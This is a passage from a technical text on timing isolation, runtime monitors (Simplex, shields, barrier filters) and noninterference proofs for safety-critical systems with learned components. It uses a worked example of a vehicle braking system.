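When the new hardware split the accelerator's bursts into single words, so that the accelerator and the core took equal turns at the memory, the program recovered to 68 per cent of its normal speed. A bandwidth budget that favoured the core brought it to about 95 per cent. An equal share of the memory is not necessarily enough to meet a deadline. If the speed component in the example vehicle depended on memory as much as this program does, equal turns would lengthen its run from 14 ms to about 20.6 ms, which still misses the slot, whereas with a budget that favoured it the run would take only 14.7 ms.

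A device can block the others by requesting a large write and then supplying the data slowly. The hardware also prevents this by holding the request back until the data are ready.

Traffic regulation did not solve contention for the cache. When the core and the accelerator reached external memory through a shared cache, the copying program ran at 4 per cent of normal speed without regulation. Splitting the bursts raised this only to 23 per cent when the accelerator worked on 64 kilobytes of data. Benz and colleagues suggest adding cache partitioning or colouring for such cases.

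They also tried more realistic programs while the accelerators ran neural networks. A car-window controller took up to 9.7 times as long as it did alone. An elevator controller did not slow down, because it mostly computed and rarely needed memory. Splitting the bursts restored the window controller to as much as 99 per cent of its normal performance, and the extra circuits took up less than 2 per cent of the chip's area. Without the splitting, a 9.7-fold slowdown would turn the speed component's 14 ms into 136 ms, longer than the whole cycle.

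### Dedicated cores

Giving a critical component its own core removes competition for processor time. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jiao* on an industrial robot arm whose controller runs 1,000 times a second. The computer had four ARM Cortex-A55 cores and also ran the robot's perception software. They recorded the arm's control network for ten minutes without partitions, and again with a static partitioning hypervisor that gave the controller its own cores.

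The largest deviation from the normal 1 ms period was 321.5 microseconds without partitions and 32.8 microseconds with them. Without partitions, about 2 per cent of the measured periods deviated by more than 50 microseconds. The controller did not miss a cycle (a period longer than 2 ms) in either recording. The experiment is therefore good evidence that partitions make control steadier, which helps several joints move together, but it does not show that they prevent missed deadlines.

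Separate cores often share a cache and the route to main memory, so a system with dedicated cores still needs memory bandwidth limits. In the example vehicle, moving the speed component to its own core would let it run for the full 100 ms, but the camera network's accelerator could still slow it down.

### Shared accelerators

Accelerators can have queues of their own, and some cannot pause a computation partway through. If the speed component's network shared such an accelerator with the camera network, a braking decision might have to wait until the accelerator had finished processing a whole image. If the speed network could preempt the camera network between layers, it would have to wait for only one layer to finish. Biondi and colleagues point out that the worst-case delays of neural-network software are especially long and unpredictable when several networks run at once. They propose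 scheduling software with guaranteed worst-case response times but do not report measurements of it.

The alternative is to divide the accelerator. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares three NVIDIA mechanisms for sharing a graphics processor (GPU), the usual accelerator for neural networks. Multi-Instance GPU divides both the computing units and the memory in hardware. Green Contexts reserve computing units through software but leave memory and buses shared. Multi-Process Service mainly reduces the overhead of switching between programs and does not isolate them.

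The researchers first found the highest rate at which each of six image classifiers could run without a late result. They then ran a second copy of each classifier alongside the first, increased the second copy's rate, and counted the first copy's late results. On an A100, a large general-purpose GPU, Multi-Instance GPU kept late results close to zero for medium-sized networks, but the largest networks had some at high rates.

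Green Contexts did not isolate the networks on the small Jetson Orin Nano. Two networks running together pushed the board close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly fell to about half its maximum. On the larger Jetson Orin AGX, with more power available and the same number of computing units per network, isolation was nearly ideal. The partitions did not divide electrical power, so the networks still shared it. Partitioning also slows networks even when it isolates them. With half the Orin Nano's GPU, the largest network's maximum rate fell from 33 images per second to 18.

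Swami got a better result on a board from the same family. Up to four other GPU programs caused no delay, and the classifier's time stayed below 11 ms under every load. But that classifier was small and ran only 10 times a second, so the GPU was idle for most of each cycle. Martín and colleagues ran their networks at the highest rate each could sustain. Swami also cautions that the GPU and processor versions used different software and number formats, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of isolation alone.

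### The network between computer and actuator

If the brake unit is on a shared vehicle network, a command can also be delayed after it leaves the computer. On Controller Area Network, which is common in cars, the lowest-numbered sender goes first when several try to transmit at once. A faulty device with a low number that transmits constantly could delay brake commands indefinitely. Engineers call this a babbling idiot failure.

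Rushby argues that the only certain protection is a separate guardian between each computer and the network, built to fail independently of the computer. If all transmissions follow a fixed timetable, the guardian needs only a copy of the timetable and a clock to block a message sent out of turn. If computers transmit in response to events, the guardian cannot check whether a message is legitimate without repeating the sender's computation, so in practice it can only limit how often each computer transmits. This is a strong reason to use a timetable on a network that carries brake commands.

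### What multicore avionics guidance requires

For aircraft, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explains how manufacturers can show that time interference is under control. It applies when any program on the processor, or the hardware itself, has one of the top three of five assurance levels.

At the top two levels, manufacturers must identify every interference channel, meaning any property of the platform that could let programs interfere with each other, and verify their protection against it. They must also allocate the processor's resources and verify that total demand does not exceed supply when all the software is running. At the third level, they may skip the interference analysis if the safety case does not depend on partitioning, but must then test all the programs together. At all three levels, they must show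 that every program has enough time to finish when all the software and hardware is running in the intended final configuration.

Manufacturers may measure programs separately if the platform provides robust partitioning. For time, this means that no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. The example vehicle's platform would not meet this standard, because the speed component is allotted 20 ms and needs 14 ms on an idle machine but 22.4 ms on a busy one. The vehicle's engineers would have to measure the speed component while the camera network was running.

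Accelerators are a less clear case. EASA exempts cores linked only by conventional avionics databuses, without shared memory, cache or interconnect. It counts co-processors and graphics processors controlled by another core as part of this category. An accelerator that shares main memory with the processor, as on the Jetson boards, probably should not qualify, although the wording is ambiguous. Manufacturers must also describe features that change clock speeds to save energy, which should draw attention to problems like the one on the Orin Nano.

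The guidance is not mandatory, but a manufacturer that uses another method must show equivalent safety. The US counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), does not have the force of law either. Neither document covers cars, though engineers could apply the same tests to them.

### How far measured limits extend

As in the pendulum experiment, the true maximum may be higher than the measured one. In Swami's experiment, the network was slightly slower on average at 75 per cent processor load (73.7 ms) than at 100 per cent (70.9 ms), so testing only the heaviest load would have missed the slower result. Yen and colleagues tested one kind of workload and expect similar benefits for others, but have not yet measured them.

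Hardware that enforces a limit gives a stronger guarantee. If a circuit caps the accelerator's memory traffic in each period, the cap holds whatever network the accelerator runs, and engineers can calculate how much bandwidth remains for the speed component. They still need to know how much bandwidth that component requires and what other resources it shares. EASA warns that interference arises in proprietary mechanisms inside the chip, which makes simulations less reliable than tests on the actual processor.

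The 1.6 slowdown in the example vehicle applies to one camera network on one chip. If developers install a larger network, or an update changes the clock settings, engineers have to time the speed component again.

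## Runtime monitors that replace or correct commands

The access table and the schedule let the speed component send the brakes any valid command, on time, whatever is on the road ahead. A runtime monitor makes this authority conditional on a check of the car's state. The speed component still owns the brakes, but when the check fails, the brake manager forwards the fallback controller's command instead.

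Engineers then need to show only that the monitor always switches before it is too late and that the fallback controller can stop the car from that point. They no longer have to show that the learned component always brakes in time.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues published in 1994 as a way to test new controllers safely on real equipment. It pairs a high-performance unverified controller with a simple verified one, and verified logic switches between them. The two controllers need not have the same abilities, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. For example, a controller that can only stop a car can serve as the fallback for a learned component that can drive it across a city.

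Each control period has the same steps:

1. The sensors measure the state of the plant.
2. The learned component proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where the plant could be one period later if that command went ahead.
4. If the fallback controller could keep the plant safe from every predicted state, the proposed command goes to the actuator.
5. Otherwise the fallback controller's command goes to the actuator, and the learned component loses its authority.

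The test in step 4 is stricter than checking whether the next state is safe. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a wall 10 m ahead has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe.

### Why the plant stays safe

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the definitions that the proof needs. Let s be the state of the plant, U the set of unsafe states, and β(s) the fallback controller's command in state s. Let f(s, a) be the state one period after command a. A recoverable region R is a set of states with two properties:

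- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R;
- R contains no state in U.

The monitor must switch whenever f(s, a) is outside R.

Suppose the plant starts in R and is in R at some later check. If the monitor lets the learned component's command a through, then f(s, a) is in R, because otherwise the monitor would have switched. If the monitor switches, the next state is f(s, β(s)), which is in R by the first property. Either way, the plant is in R at the next check and, by induction, at every check after that. Since R contains no unsafe state, the plant is never in an unsafe state when the monitor checks.

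The proof makes no assumption about how the learned component chooses a, so the same guarantee holds for a network of any size, even if its output is random.

Two refinements bring the proof closer to real machines. The monitor can't predict the next state exactly, so it should switch if any possible next state is outside R. The plant could become unsafe between two checks, so *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) also requires a switch if the proposed command could lead to an unsafe state at any time before the next check.

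### The switching rule for the example vehicle

Let d be the gap to a stationary obstacle, v the car's speed and b the deceleration that the fallback controller can guarantee, here 5 m/s². The fallback controller needs v²/(2b) metres to stop the car, so the car is recoverable while d is at least that large, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The set of recoverable states has both properties in the definition. A recoverable car stays recoverable while the fallback controller brakes, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, and the car has not hit the obstacle in any of these states.

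A monitor that switched at 40 m would still be too late, because it checks only every 0.1 s and the car may spend the time until the next check accelerating. In the access table, the speed component writes to the throttle directly and the monitor has no port for reading proposed commands. It has to assume the worst, which for this car is an acceleration of 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car would cover

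20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m

and reach 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes

20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.21 m.

The monitor must therefore switch when the gap is below 43.22 m. For a check every T seconds and a worst acceleration a, the general rule is to switch when

d < vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

This rule, one of three methods that Phan and colleagues list, shrinks the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one period. If the model gives a single next state, a monitor that can read the proposed command can instead simulate one period with it. If the model leaves the next state uncertain, the monitor can compute the set of all states that the plant might reach.

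Phan and colleagues simulate one period for a small rover that drives among obstacles in a computer model. Their monitor switches if the rover's smallest distance reading after that period would be less than its braking distance plus 0.21 m. Of the 0.21 m, 0.2 m is clearance and 0.01 m allows for an obstacle that sticks out between two neighbouring sensors' lines of sight.

### Returning authority to the learned component

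In early versions of Simplex, an unverified controller that lost authority stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it manually. This is safe but impractical for a car, which would need a technician after every intervention.

Returning authority as soon as the switching condition no longer holds would make the example vehicle's brakes chatter. Suppose the monitor switches at 20 m/s with a gap of 43.20 m. After one period of full braking, the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s with a gap of 41.23 m. The threshold at that speed is 41.17 m, so the learned component regains control after a tenth of a second. If it accelerates again, the monitor switches again at the next check. The car never becomes unrecoverable, but it alternates between full braking and acceleration.

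To avoid repeated switching between controllers, designers make the condition for returning authority to the learned component stricter than the condition for removing it. Phan and colleagues' rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the learned component loses authority when the rover's smallest distance reading would fall below 0.41 m and regains it only at 0.81 m, which leaves room for several more periods at full speed. Two other systems simulate the learned component's behaviour for some time ahead and return authority only if the monitor would not have to switch during that time.

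The switching logic, as Damare and colleagues write it, does not check the learned component's command in the period when authority returns. Safety in that period therefore depends on their return rule, which they call a heuristic that does not affect safety. Phan and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding return in any state where the monitor would switch. Running the ordinary check on the first command after the return would also work.

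### Shields for discrete actions

While Simplex replaces the controller, often for many periods, a shield replaces or forbids single actions and otherwise leaves the learned component in control. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys shields for systems with a finite number of states and actions. Engineers supply a safety rule in formal logic and a model of everything in the environment that is relevant to the rule. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation, and finds every action after which the environment can never succeed. The shield allows exactly these actions.

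A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the available actions before the learned component chooses. A post-shield lets the component choose and overwrites the choice if it is unsafe.

Suppose the designers of the example vehicle route both throttle and brake commands through the monitor, and limit the speed component to four actions. At 20 m/s, a shield could use this table:

| Action | Acceleration | Distance in the next 0.1 s | Stopping distance after that | Smallest gap at which the action is allowed |
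|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | +3 m/s² | 2.015 m | 41.21 m | 43.22 m |
| Hold speed | 0 | 2.000 m | 40.00 m | 42.00 m |
| Brake gently | −2 m/s² | 1.990 m | 39.20 m | 41.19 m |
| Brake fully | −5 m/s² | 1.975 m | 38.03 m | 40.00 m |

At a gap of 42.5 m, the shield forbids only acceleration. The Simplex monitor must allow for the worst case, so it would already have applied full braking.

A shield computed in advance must classify every action in every reachable state as safe or unsafe, so for a large environment it takes very long to compute and needs an enormous table. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that analyses only the next few decisions while the system runs, but its computing time has no worst-case limit. They recommend it for machines that can safely stop and wait for an answer, which a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot do.

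Random behavior in the environment sometimes makes a perfect guarantee impossible. In these cases, probabilistic shields block an action if its probability of satisfying the safety rule is below a chosen threshold. Designers can lower the threshold to allow more risk in exchange for better performance.

### Barrier-function filters

A barrier-function filter suits continuously varying commands, such as steering angles and braking forces, better than a list of permitted actions does. It changes the proposed command by the smallest amount that makes it safe.

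The filter relies on a function h of the plant's state x that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive elsewhere. If the plant changes at the rate f(x, u) under command u, the rate of change of h is ∇h(x)·f(x, u), where ∇h is the gradient of h. A command is acceptable if

∇h(x)·f(x, u) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. Far from danger h is large, so the inequality lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A plant that starts with h ≥ 0 and always meets the inequality therefore never becomes unsafe.

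If the learned component proposes u_L, the filter solves this problem in every period:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over the commands u that the actuator can deliver,
subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0.

For the example vehicle, let h = d − v²/(2b), which is the gap left over after an emergency stop, and let σ(h) = 5h. With acceleration a as the command, the inequality becomes

a ≤ −b + 5bh/v.

At 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, the acceleration limit is 7.5 m/s², which is more than the engine can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. At 44 m the limit is 0, so the filter cuts a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² to zero and the car holds its speed. At 42 m the filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it requires full braking. With a single command, the optimisation takes the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit.

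The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the Simplex monitor. It starts to limit a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² at 46.4 m, while the Simplex monitor does nothing until 43.22 m. At 43.1 m, the monitor applies the full 5 m/s² and the filter only about 1.1 m/s². Because the inequality applies only to a single instant, a filter that runs ten times a second also needs some margin for movement between checks.

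A corrected command comes from neither the speed component nor the fallback controller, so it violates the single-writer property unless designers list the filter as a fallback for the brakes. A single filter that covers both steering and braking needs care because it searches for the nearest safe pair of commands, so a change in the proposed steering angle could change the brake command.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, raise several objections to filters. The optimisation is easy to solve when the command enters the plant's equations linearly, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee that a solver will finish in time. The optimisation can also have no solution, because the inequality applies only to the present moment and the actuator has limits. In the example, a car with a gap of less than 40 m would have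 to brake harder than it can. Near the boundary, small fluctuations in the measurements can switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. Finding a valid h for a complicated plant with limited actuators is an open problem. These objections suggest that a system with a filter still needs a fallback controller for when the solver fails or runs late.

A weighted average of the two controllers' commands would make the handover smoother, with more weight on the fallback controller as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command is to go straight ahead.

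### A barrier-based Simplex on a microgrid

Barrier functions can also determine when a Simplex monitor switches. Damare and colleagues did this for a microgrid, a small electricity network that can run with or without the main grid. A neural network regulated the output voltage of its solar panels, and a conventional controller was the fallback. The safety rule was to keep the voltage within 3 per cent of 480 volts.

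They first built a barrier function h showing that the conventional controller was safe. In each period, their monitor estimates the value that h will have one period ahead if the proposed command u goes through. The estimate ĥ(x, u) comes from a Taylor expansion, which uses the current value of h and its rates of change. The monitor switches if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0,

where λ(u) is the largest possible error of the expansion. That error limit holds only within the plant's normal operating range, so the monitor also switches if the state could leave the range before the next check. Engineers compute most of this in advance. The barrier functions were polynomials with between 41 and 92 terms, which a small processor can evaluate quickly.

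To measure how early the monitor switches, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. In 100 simulated runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 periods, and without it the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. At 3.2 ms per period, the monitor let the bad controller run until about 9 ms before a violation.

The properly trained network never triggered a switch in 100 runs of each of three microgrid layouts. In the simplest layout, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 ms on average, compared with 102.3 ms for the conventional controller. The fallback controller alone would be safe but slower, which is the usual reason for accepting the complication of a monitor. Damare and colleagues also searched for small changes to the network's inputs that would make it propose an unrecoverable command. At most 0.008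 per cent of their attempts succeeded, and they report that the monitor switched in time.

The proof assumes that the equations describe the microgrid exactly. Damare and colleagues compared their equations with a more detailed simulator and found voltage differences of up to 0.21 per cent. A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to inexact equations if engineers know an upper limit on the error. It also covers plants that switch between operating modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges.

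### A pendulum and a rover behind a hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues' pendulum experiment combined a Simplex monitor with hypervisor isolation. The neural network ran under Linux, while the monitor and the four-gain controller ran in the protected compartment under a small real-time operating system.

Nesti and colleagues' monitor reduces the pendulum's state to one number, xᵀPx, where x holds the four measured quantities and P is a 4 × 4 matrix. The states where this number is below 1 form an ellipsoid. They estimated P so that the ellipsoid would be as large as possible while containing only states from which the four-gain controller can recover. The network loses authority when the number reaches 1 and regains it below 0.1, a threshold they chose by experiment. Computing the number never took more than 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples.

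The monitor runs every 2 ms, twice per control period, and also checks that the network has delivered a new command, so it can treat a late command like a dangerous one. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the four-gain controller, which steadied the pole before the network resumed control.

This monitor omits the prediction in step 3 and checks only the current state, so a bad enough command could take the pole from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. The invariant's proof does not cover that case. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and say they ignored it because time and computing resources were tight and the ellipsoid lies well inside the true recoverable region. It never happened in their tests. They also simulated starts from the ellipsoid's boundary, varying the pendulum's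 physical parameters by 5 per cent, and the controller never failed. That is reasonable evidence for this pendulum, but testing a sample of starting points cannot rule out failure from an untested one.

The other machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove down a 20 m corridor with two turns. A neural network took three distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and proposed a speed and a turning rate. The monitor used only the LiDAR, because distances estimated from camera images are less accurate and usually require another learned component. It defined three zones around the rover. The protected software capped the speed at 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s in the outer two zones, and stopped the rover in the innermost zone until a person confirmed that it could continue.

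A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100 ms period. The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the network's output. The rover weaved more and entered the outer zones, where the caps took effect, but it finished the course without an emergency stop. The network's output normally stays within 1 m/s, so the caps made no difference in ordinary runs.

The rover is weaker evidence than the pendulum. Its zones came from braking trials on a slippery floor, not from a proof. The researchers tested the front zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, but kept the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the corridor, which was only about 2 m wide. The protected compartment ran a stripped-down Linux with ROS, which is far from the simple verified software that Simplex assumes. The article describes individual runs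 and does not count successes over many trials. Three of its seven authors also hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor. These limitations don't cast doubt on the basic design, but they leave open how often the rover's monitor would fail.

### Training a component behind a monitor

A monitor can hide the faults of the component it supervises. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum, and in some training runs they replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one and recorded the safe one as the training example. These networks appeared safe throughout training. When the researchers tested them without the monitor from 1,000 starting points, every run ended in an unrecoverable command, typically after about 15 of 500 steps. Networks that were instead penalized for such commands produced none. The first networks probably failed because they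 had never learned that those commands were bad.

Neural Simplex, their extension of the original architecture, uses this result. While the fallback controller has authority, the network continues to propose commands, which are not executed, and a training program penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. On the simulated rover, the monitor switched to the fallback controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 rounds of retraining. In tests without a monitor from 1,000 starting points, the retrained network reached its target in 970 runs, compared with 865 for the original network, and proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, compared with 100.

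The researchers got a similar result with a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The fallback controller could only turn the pump off, since no controller can remove insulin from the body. They deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor switched to the fallback controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

After a system retrains its network in the field, any tests that engineers ran on the original network no longer apply. The Simplex invariant still holds because it does not depend on the network, so the system relies more heavily on its monitor.

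### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes a correct model of the plant, a true measurement of its state, a fallback controller that works and a check that finishes on time. Suppose the example vehicle's monitor measures a gap of exactly 43.22 m at 20 m/s and leaves the speed component in charge. The component accelerates at 3 m/s² for one period, and the fallback controller then brakes. If all four assumptions hold, the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. The table shows what happens if one of them fails.

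| Assumption | How it fails | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | A wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s² | 9.1 m/s |
| True state | The measured gap is 3 m too long | 5.5 m/s |
| Working fallback | The throttle stays open, so net braking is 2 m/s² | 15.7 m/s |
| Check on time | The monitor misses one check | 5.7 m/s |

Engineers can add margin for errors whose size they know. If braking might be as low as 4 m/s², the monitor should use that figure and switch at 53.53 m. Unknown errors are harder to allow for. Könighofer and colleagues describe monitors that measure disturbances during operation and adjust their limits, but a sudden increase in disturbance can make the system unsafe until the monitor has adjusted. Another monitor that steers hard during braking would also leave less tyre grip for braking.

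Even a good simulation can make a monitor look more effective than it is. Jäger and colleagues used a simulator with the same equations as their proof to confirm that predicting one period ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulator, and finally a real robot, to find how far ahead the monitor had to predict when the equations were only approximate.

The state estimate can be wrong even when every sensor works. In the example schedule, the monitor starts 80 ms after the camera network. At 20 m/s, the car covers 1.6 m in that time, so the monitor has to subtract 1.6 m from the measured gap. The gap measurement also comes from a learned component. Nesti and colleagues avoided this dependence on their rover by using LiDAR. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), safety software and learned perception work together.

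The throttle failure is the worst in the table. It is also the easiest to prevent, because a throttle manager could cut engine power at the handover.

Simple checks have a clear timing advantage. Jäger and colleagues' robot had to stay within 1 m of its path, and its switching logic took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Computing all reachable states during operation allows more freedom but may not finish within the control period. The brake manager should therefore select the fallback controller if it receives no decision from the monitor.

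### The cost of needless interventions

An overly cautious monitor takes authority away from a component that is working correctly, which can be dangerous. For example, a car that brakes fully on a motorway for no reason endangers the traffic behind it.

Much of the caution comes from worst-case assumptions. The 43.22 m threshold treats the obstacle as stationary. Applied to a car ahead also travelling at 20 m/s, it would forbid following closer than about 2.2 seconds behind, even though that car cannot stop instantly. If designers assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 m to stop, and the required gap falls to 18.22 m. The monitor then intervenes far less often, but its guarantee also depends on the car ahead braking no harder than assumed.

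Engineers can reduce needless interventions by describing the recoverable region more precisely, which requires no new assumption about other road users. A single ellipsoid takes little computation to check but usually leaves out many recoverable states. Jäger and colleagues computed separate regions in advance for different path curvatures, and their monitor uses only the regions that match the path immediately ahead. They also gave the monitor several fallback controllers with different speeds and look-ahead distances. The learned component keeps its authority as long as at least one fallback controller could recover the robot.

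It is hard to tell which method interferes least. Könighofer and colleagues found that researchers lacked shared test problems, and that the usual measures, such as computing overhead, do not show how often a monitor intervenes unnecessarily. Damare and colleagues counted the periods between the switch and the violation. This measure is a useful exception because designers could run the same test on any Simplex monitor by giving it a controller they know will fail.

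## What isolation proves and what it leaves open

The access table and the schedule are meant to limit what the other components can do to the speed component. To prove that a kernel enforces this limit, engineers need an exact statement of it. Rushby gives two such statements, which are no longer equivalent once components send each other data.

### Two benchmarks for partitioning

Rushby's first benchmark is the ideal system described earlier, with separate computers joined by dedicated lines. Designers can use it to look for weaknesses, because a fault could spread through anything that partitions share but separate computers would not. It is less useful to the people who write the speed component, because they cannot test their program on a system that nobody is going to build.

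The second benchmark requires that the software in one partition behave and perform the same whatever software runs in the others. Rushby credits the idea to three engineers at the avionics company Collins. If the computer meets this benchmark, developers can test the speed component on it with the other partitions empty, and the results still hold after the other teams add their software.

With the camera partition empty, however, the speed component has no obstacles to brake for, so the testers have to fill it with a stub, a small program that supplies prepared data. When the real camera network replaces the stub, the speed component's behaviour should depend on that network. The second benchmark, taken literally, rules this out. Rushby concludes that the benchmark must be qualified to allow intended communication and nothing else. The first benchmark needs no such qualification because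 its ideal system already includes the dedicated lines.

### Noninterference

An access table alone cannot supply the qualification. Rushby describes a file system in which no partition can read or write another's files, but every file name must be unique across the machine. Without exceeding its access rights, a faulty partition could create a file under a name that another partition needs, and the other partition's attempt to create its own file would then fail.

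Security researchers met this problem first, because a spy can use the same trick to send a message. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer proposed a test that ignores access rights and looks only at behaviour. Treat the computer as a machine that changes state with each input and produces an output. Every input belongs to one component. Let run(h) be the state after a history h of inputs, out(s, i) the output that input i produces in state s, and h∖A the history that remains after deleting all of A's inputs. Component A does not interfere with component B if, for every history h and every input i that belongs to B,

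out(run(h), i) = out(run(h∖A), i).

In words, deleting everything A ever did must leave B's outputs unchanged.

The number of histories is unlimited, so nobody can check them all. Three unwinding conditions replace that task with checks on single steps. Here step(s, i) is the state that follows s after input i, and s ~B t means that the states s and t look the same to B.

- **Output consistency:** if s ~B t and i belongs to B, then out(s, i) = out(t, i). B's output depends only on what B can see.
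- **Step consistency:** if s ~B t, then step(s, i) ~B step(t, i) for every input i. Two states that look alike to B still look alike after the same input.
- **Local respect:** if i belongs to A, then s ~B step(s, i). Nothing A does changes what B sees.

Running the full history and the shortened one side by side from the same starting state shows why these conditions are enough. When an input occurs in both histories, step consistency keeps the two states indistinguishable to B. An input that occurs only in the full history came from A, so by local respect it leaves the state indistinguishable to B from what it was before. The two final states are therefore indistinguishable to B, and by output consistency they produce the same output.

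### A turning flag

Suppose the designers of the example vehicle want it to brake more gently in bends, where the tyres need some of their grip for cornering. They have the steering component set a one-bit "turning" flag, which the speed component reads. When the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead, the speed component brakes at 5 m/s² if the flag is clear and at 2.5 m/s² if it is set.

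Take a history with two inputs, in which the steering component detects a bend and the speed component then detects the obstacle:

(steering: bend), (speed: obstacle) → brake at 2.5 m/s².

Delete the steering component's input and run the rest:

(speed: obstacle) → brake at 5 m/s².

The outputs differ, so the steering component interferes with the speed component. The single-writer property holds in both runs because the speed component wrote both brake commands.

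However the engineers define the speed component's view, one of the unwinding conditions fails. If the view includes the flag, the steering component changes part of that view, and local respect fails. If they leave the flag out, two states that are identical in that view lead to different braking, and output consistency fails.

The designers wanted this on a real bend, but on a straight road, a faulty steering component that sets the flag would halve the braking. The car would need 80 m to stop instead of 40 m and would reach the obstacle at 10 m/s. The runtime monitor would prevent the crash, since neither it nor the fallback controller reads the flag. Under the switching rule worked out earlier, it would take over at a gap of about 24 m, and the car would stop less than 2 m short of the obstacle.

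### Permitted channels

Designers who want to keep the flag can declare it a permitted channel. But with only two components, allowing the steering component to influence the speed component leaves no inputs to delete, so the test passes every influence in that direction, not just a harmless flag.

With three components, designers can specify the route by which one influences another. Suppose they add a small checker that passes the flag on only if the measured steering angle confirms a turn. Steering may then influence speed only through the checker. In Rushby's standard example, which has the same form, an encryption controller receives plain messages on one side and sends encrypted ones from the other. Everything that crosses must go through either the encryption device or a bypass for address headers.

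Ordinary noninterference cannot express such a rule because it requires permissions to be transitive. If steering may influence the checker and the checker may influence speed, then steering may also influence speed by any route at all. Intransitive noninterference drops this requirement by deleting fewer inputs. It keeps a steering input if the checker acted afterwards and could have passed on its effect, and deletes it otherwise:

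- In (steering: bend), (checker: forward), (speed: obstacle), the bend stays, so gentle braking is acceptable.
- In (steering: bend), (speed: obstacle), the test deletes the bend, so the car must brake at 5 m/s².

If the steering component could write the flag straight into the speed component's memory, the second history would give 2.5 m/s² and the design would fail.

Only step consistency has to change. For an input i that belongs to component C, the weaker condition is:

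if s ~B t and s ~C t, then step(s, i) ~B step(t, i).

After the checker forwards the flag, the state visible to the speed component may depend only on what was visible to it and to the checker before. The definition is easy to get wrong. Haigh and Young worked out which inputs to keep but published an incorrect unwinding condition, which Rushby later corrected.

### The case against noninterference

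Rushby argues that noninterference is the wrong model for partitioning. One reason is that it covers only whether information can flow from A to B, not how the flow affects B. A message in the agreed buffer and a stray write over B's private data both count as interference. The intransitive version can distinguish the two if the designers treat the buffer as a third component, as with the checker, but Rushby finds this artificial. It would be fairer to call this extra work than a flaw, at least where the third component does something useful.

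Rushby's more basic objection is that partitioning and noninterference are different kinds of claim. Partitioning is a safety property, which each run meets or breaks by itself, while noninterference is a condition on the whole set of runs. If the steering partition writes to the brake register, an engineer can point to the moment of the violation in that run's log. But a log in which the car braked at 2.5 m/s² does not show what the car would have done without the steering component's input, so to detect interference the engineer has to compare that run with another. Benattar, Cassez and colleagues (2012), in *Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems*, likewise place noninterference outside the usual classification of system properties.

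Engineers often prove a simple specification correct and then show that the program does only what the specification allows. That method preserves safety properties but can lose noninterference. Suppose a specification lets the speed component brake at either 4.9 or 5 m/s², chosen at random. A program that picks 4.9 whenever the steering component is turning meets this specification, but its output depends on the steering component. Rushby gives a similar example with odd and even numbers. The objection is weaker than it was in 1999, because later proofs avoided the problem by restricting random choice in the specification and proving the unwinding conditions step by step.

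Security engineers assume that any component may be hostile, whereas Rushby, writing about partitioning, is willing to trust components that are not faulty to protect themselves. He imagines two components that take turns on a processor, restart from the beginning in each slot and share some scratch memory. If engineers have verified that each works correctly whatever the memory contains at the start, sharing it is safe, although a hostile component could read what the other left behind.

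### When the receiver is a learned component

The scratch-memory argument depends on someone having verified the receiver for every possible content of the memory. Engineers can do this for a short conventional program that overwrites the memory before reading it, but generally not for a learned component's response to a message, because there is no complete specification to check the response against. A network that brakes badly after an odd message may not be faulty in Rushby's sense, since it computes exactly the function that training produced.

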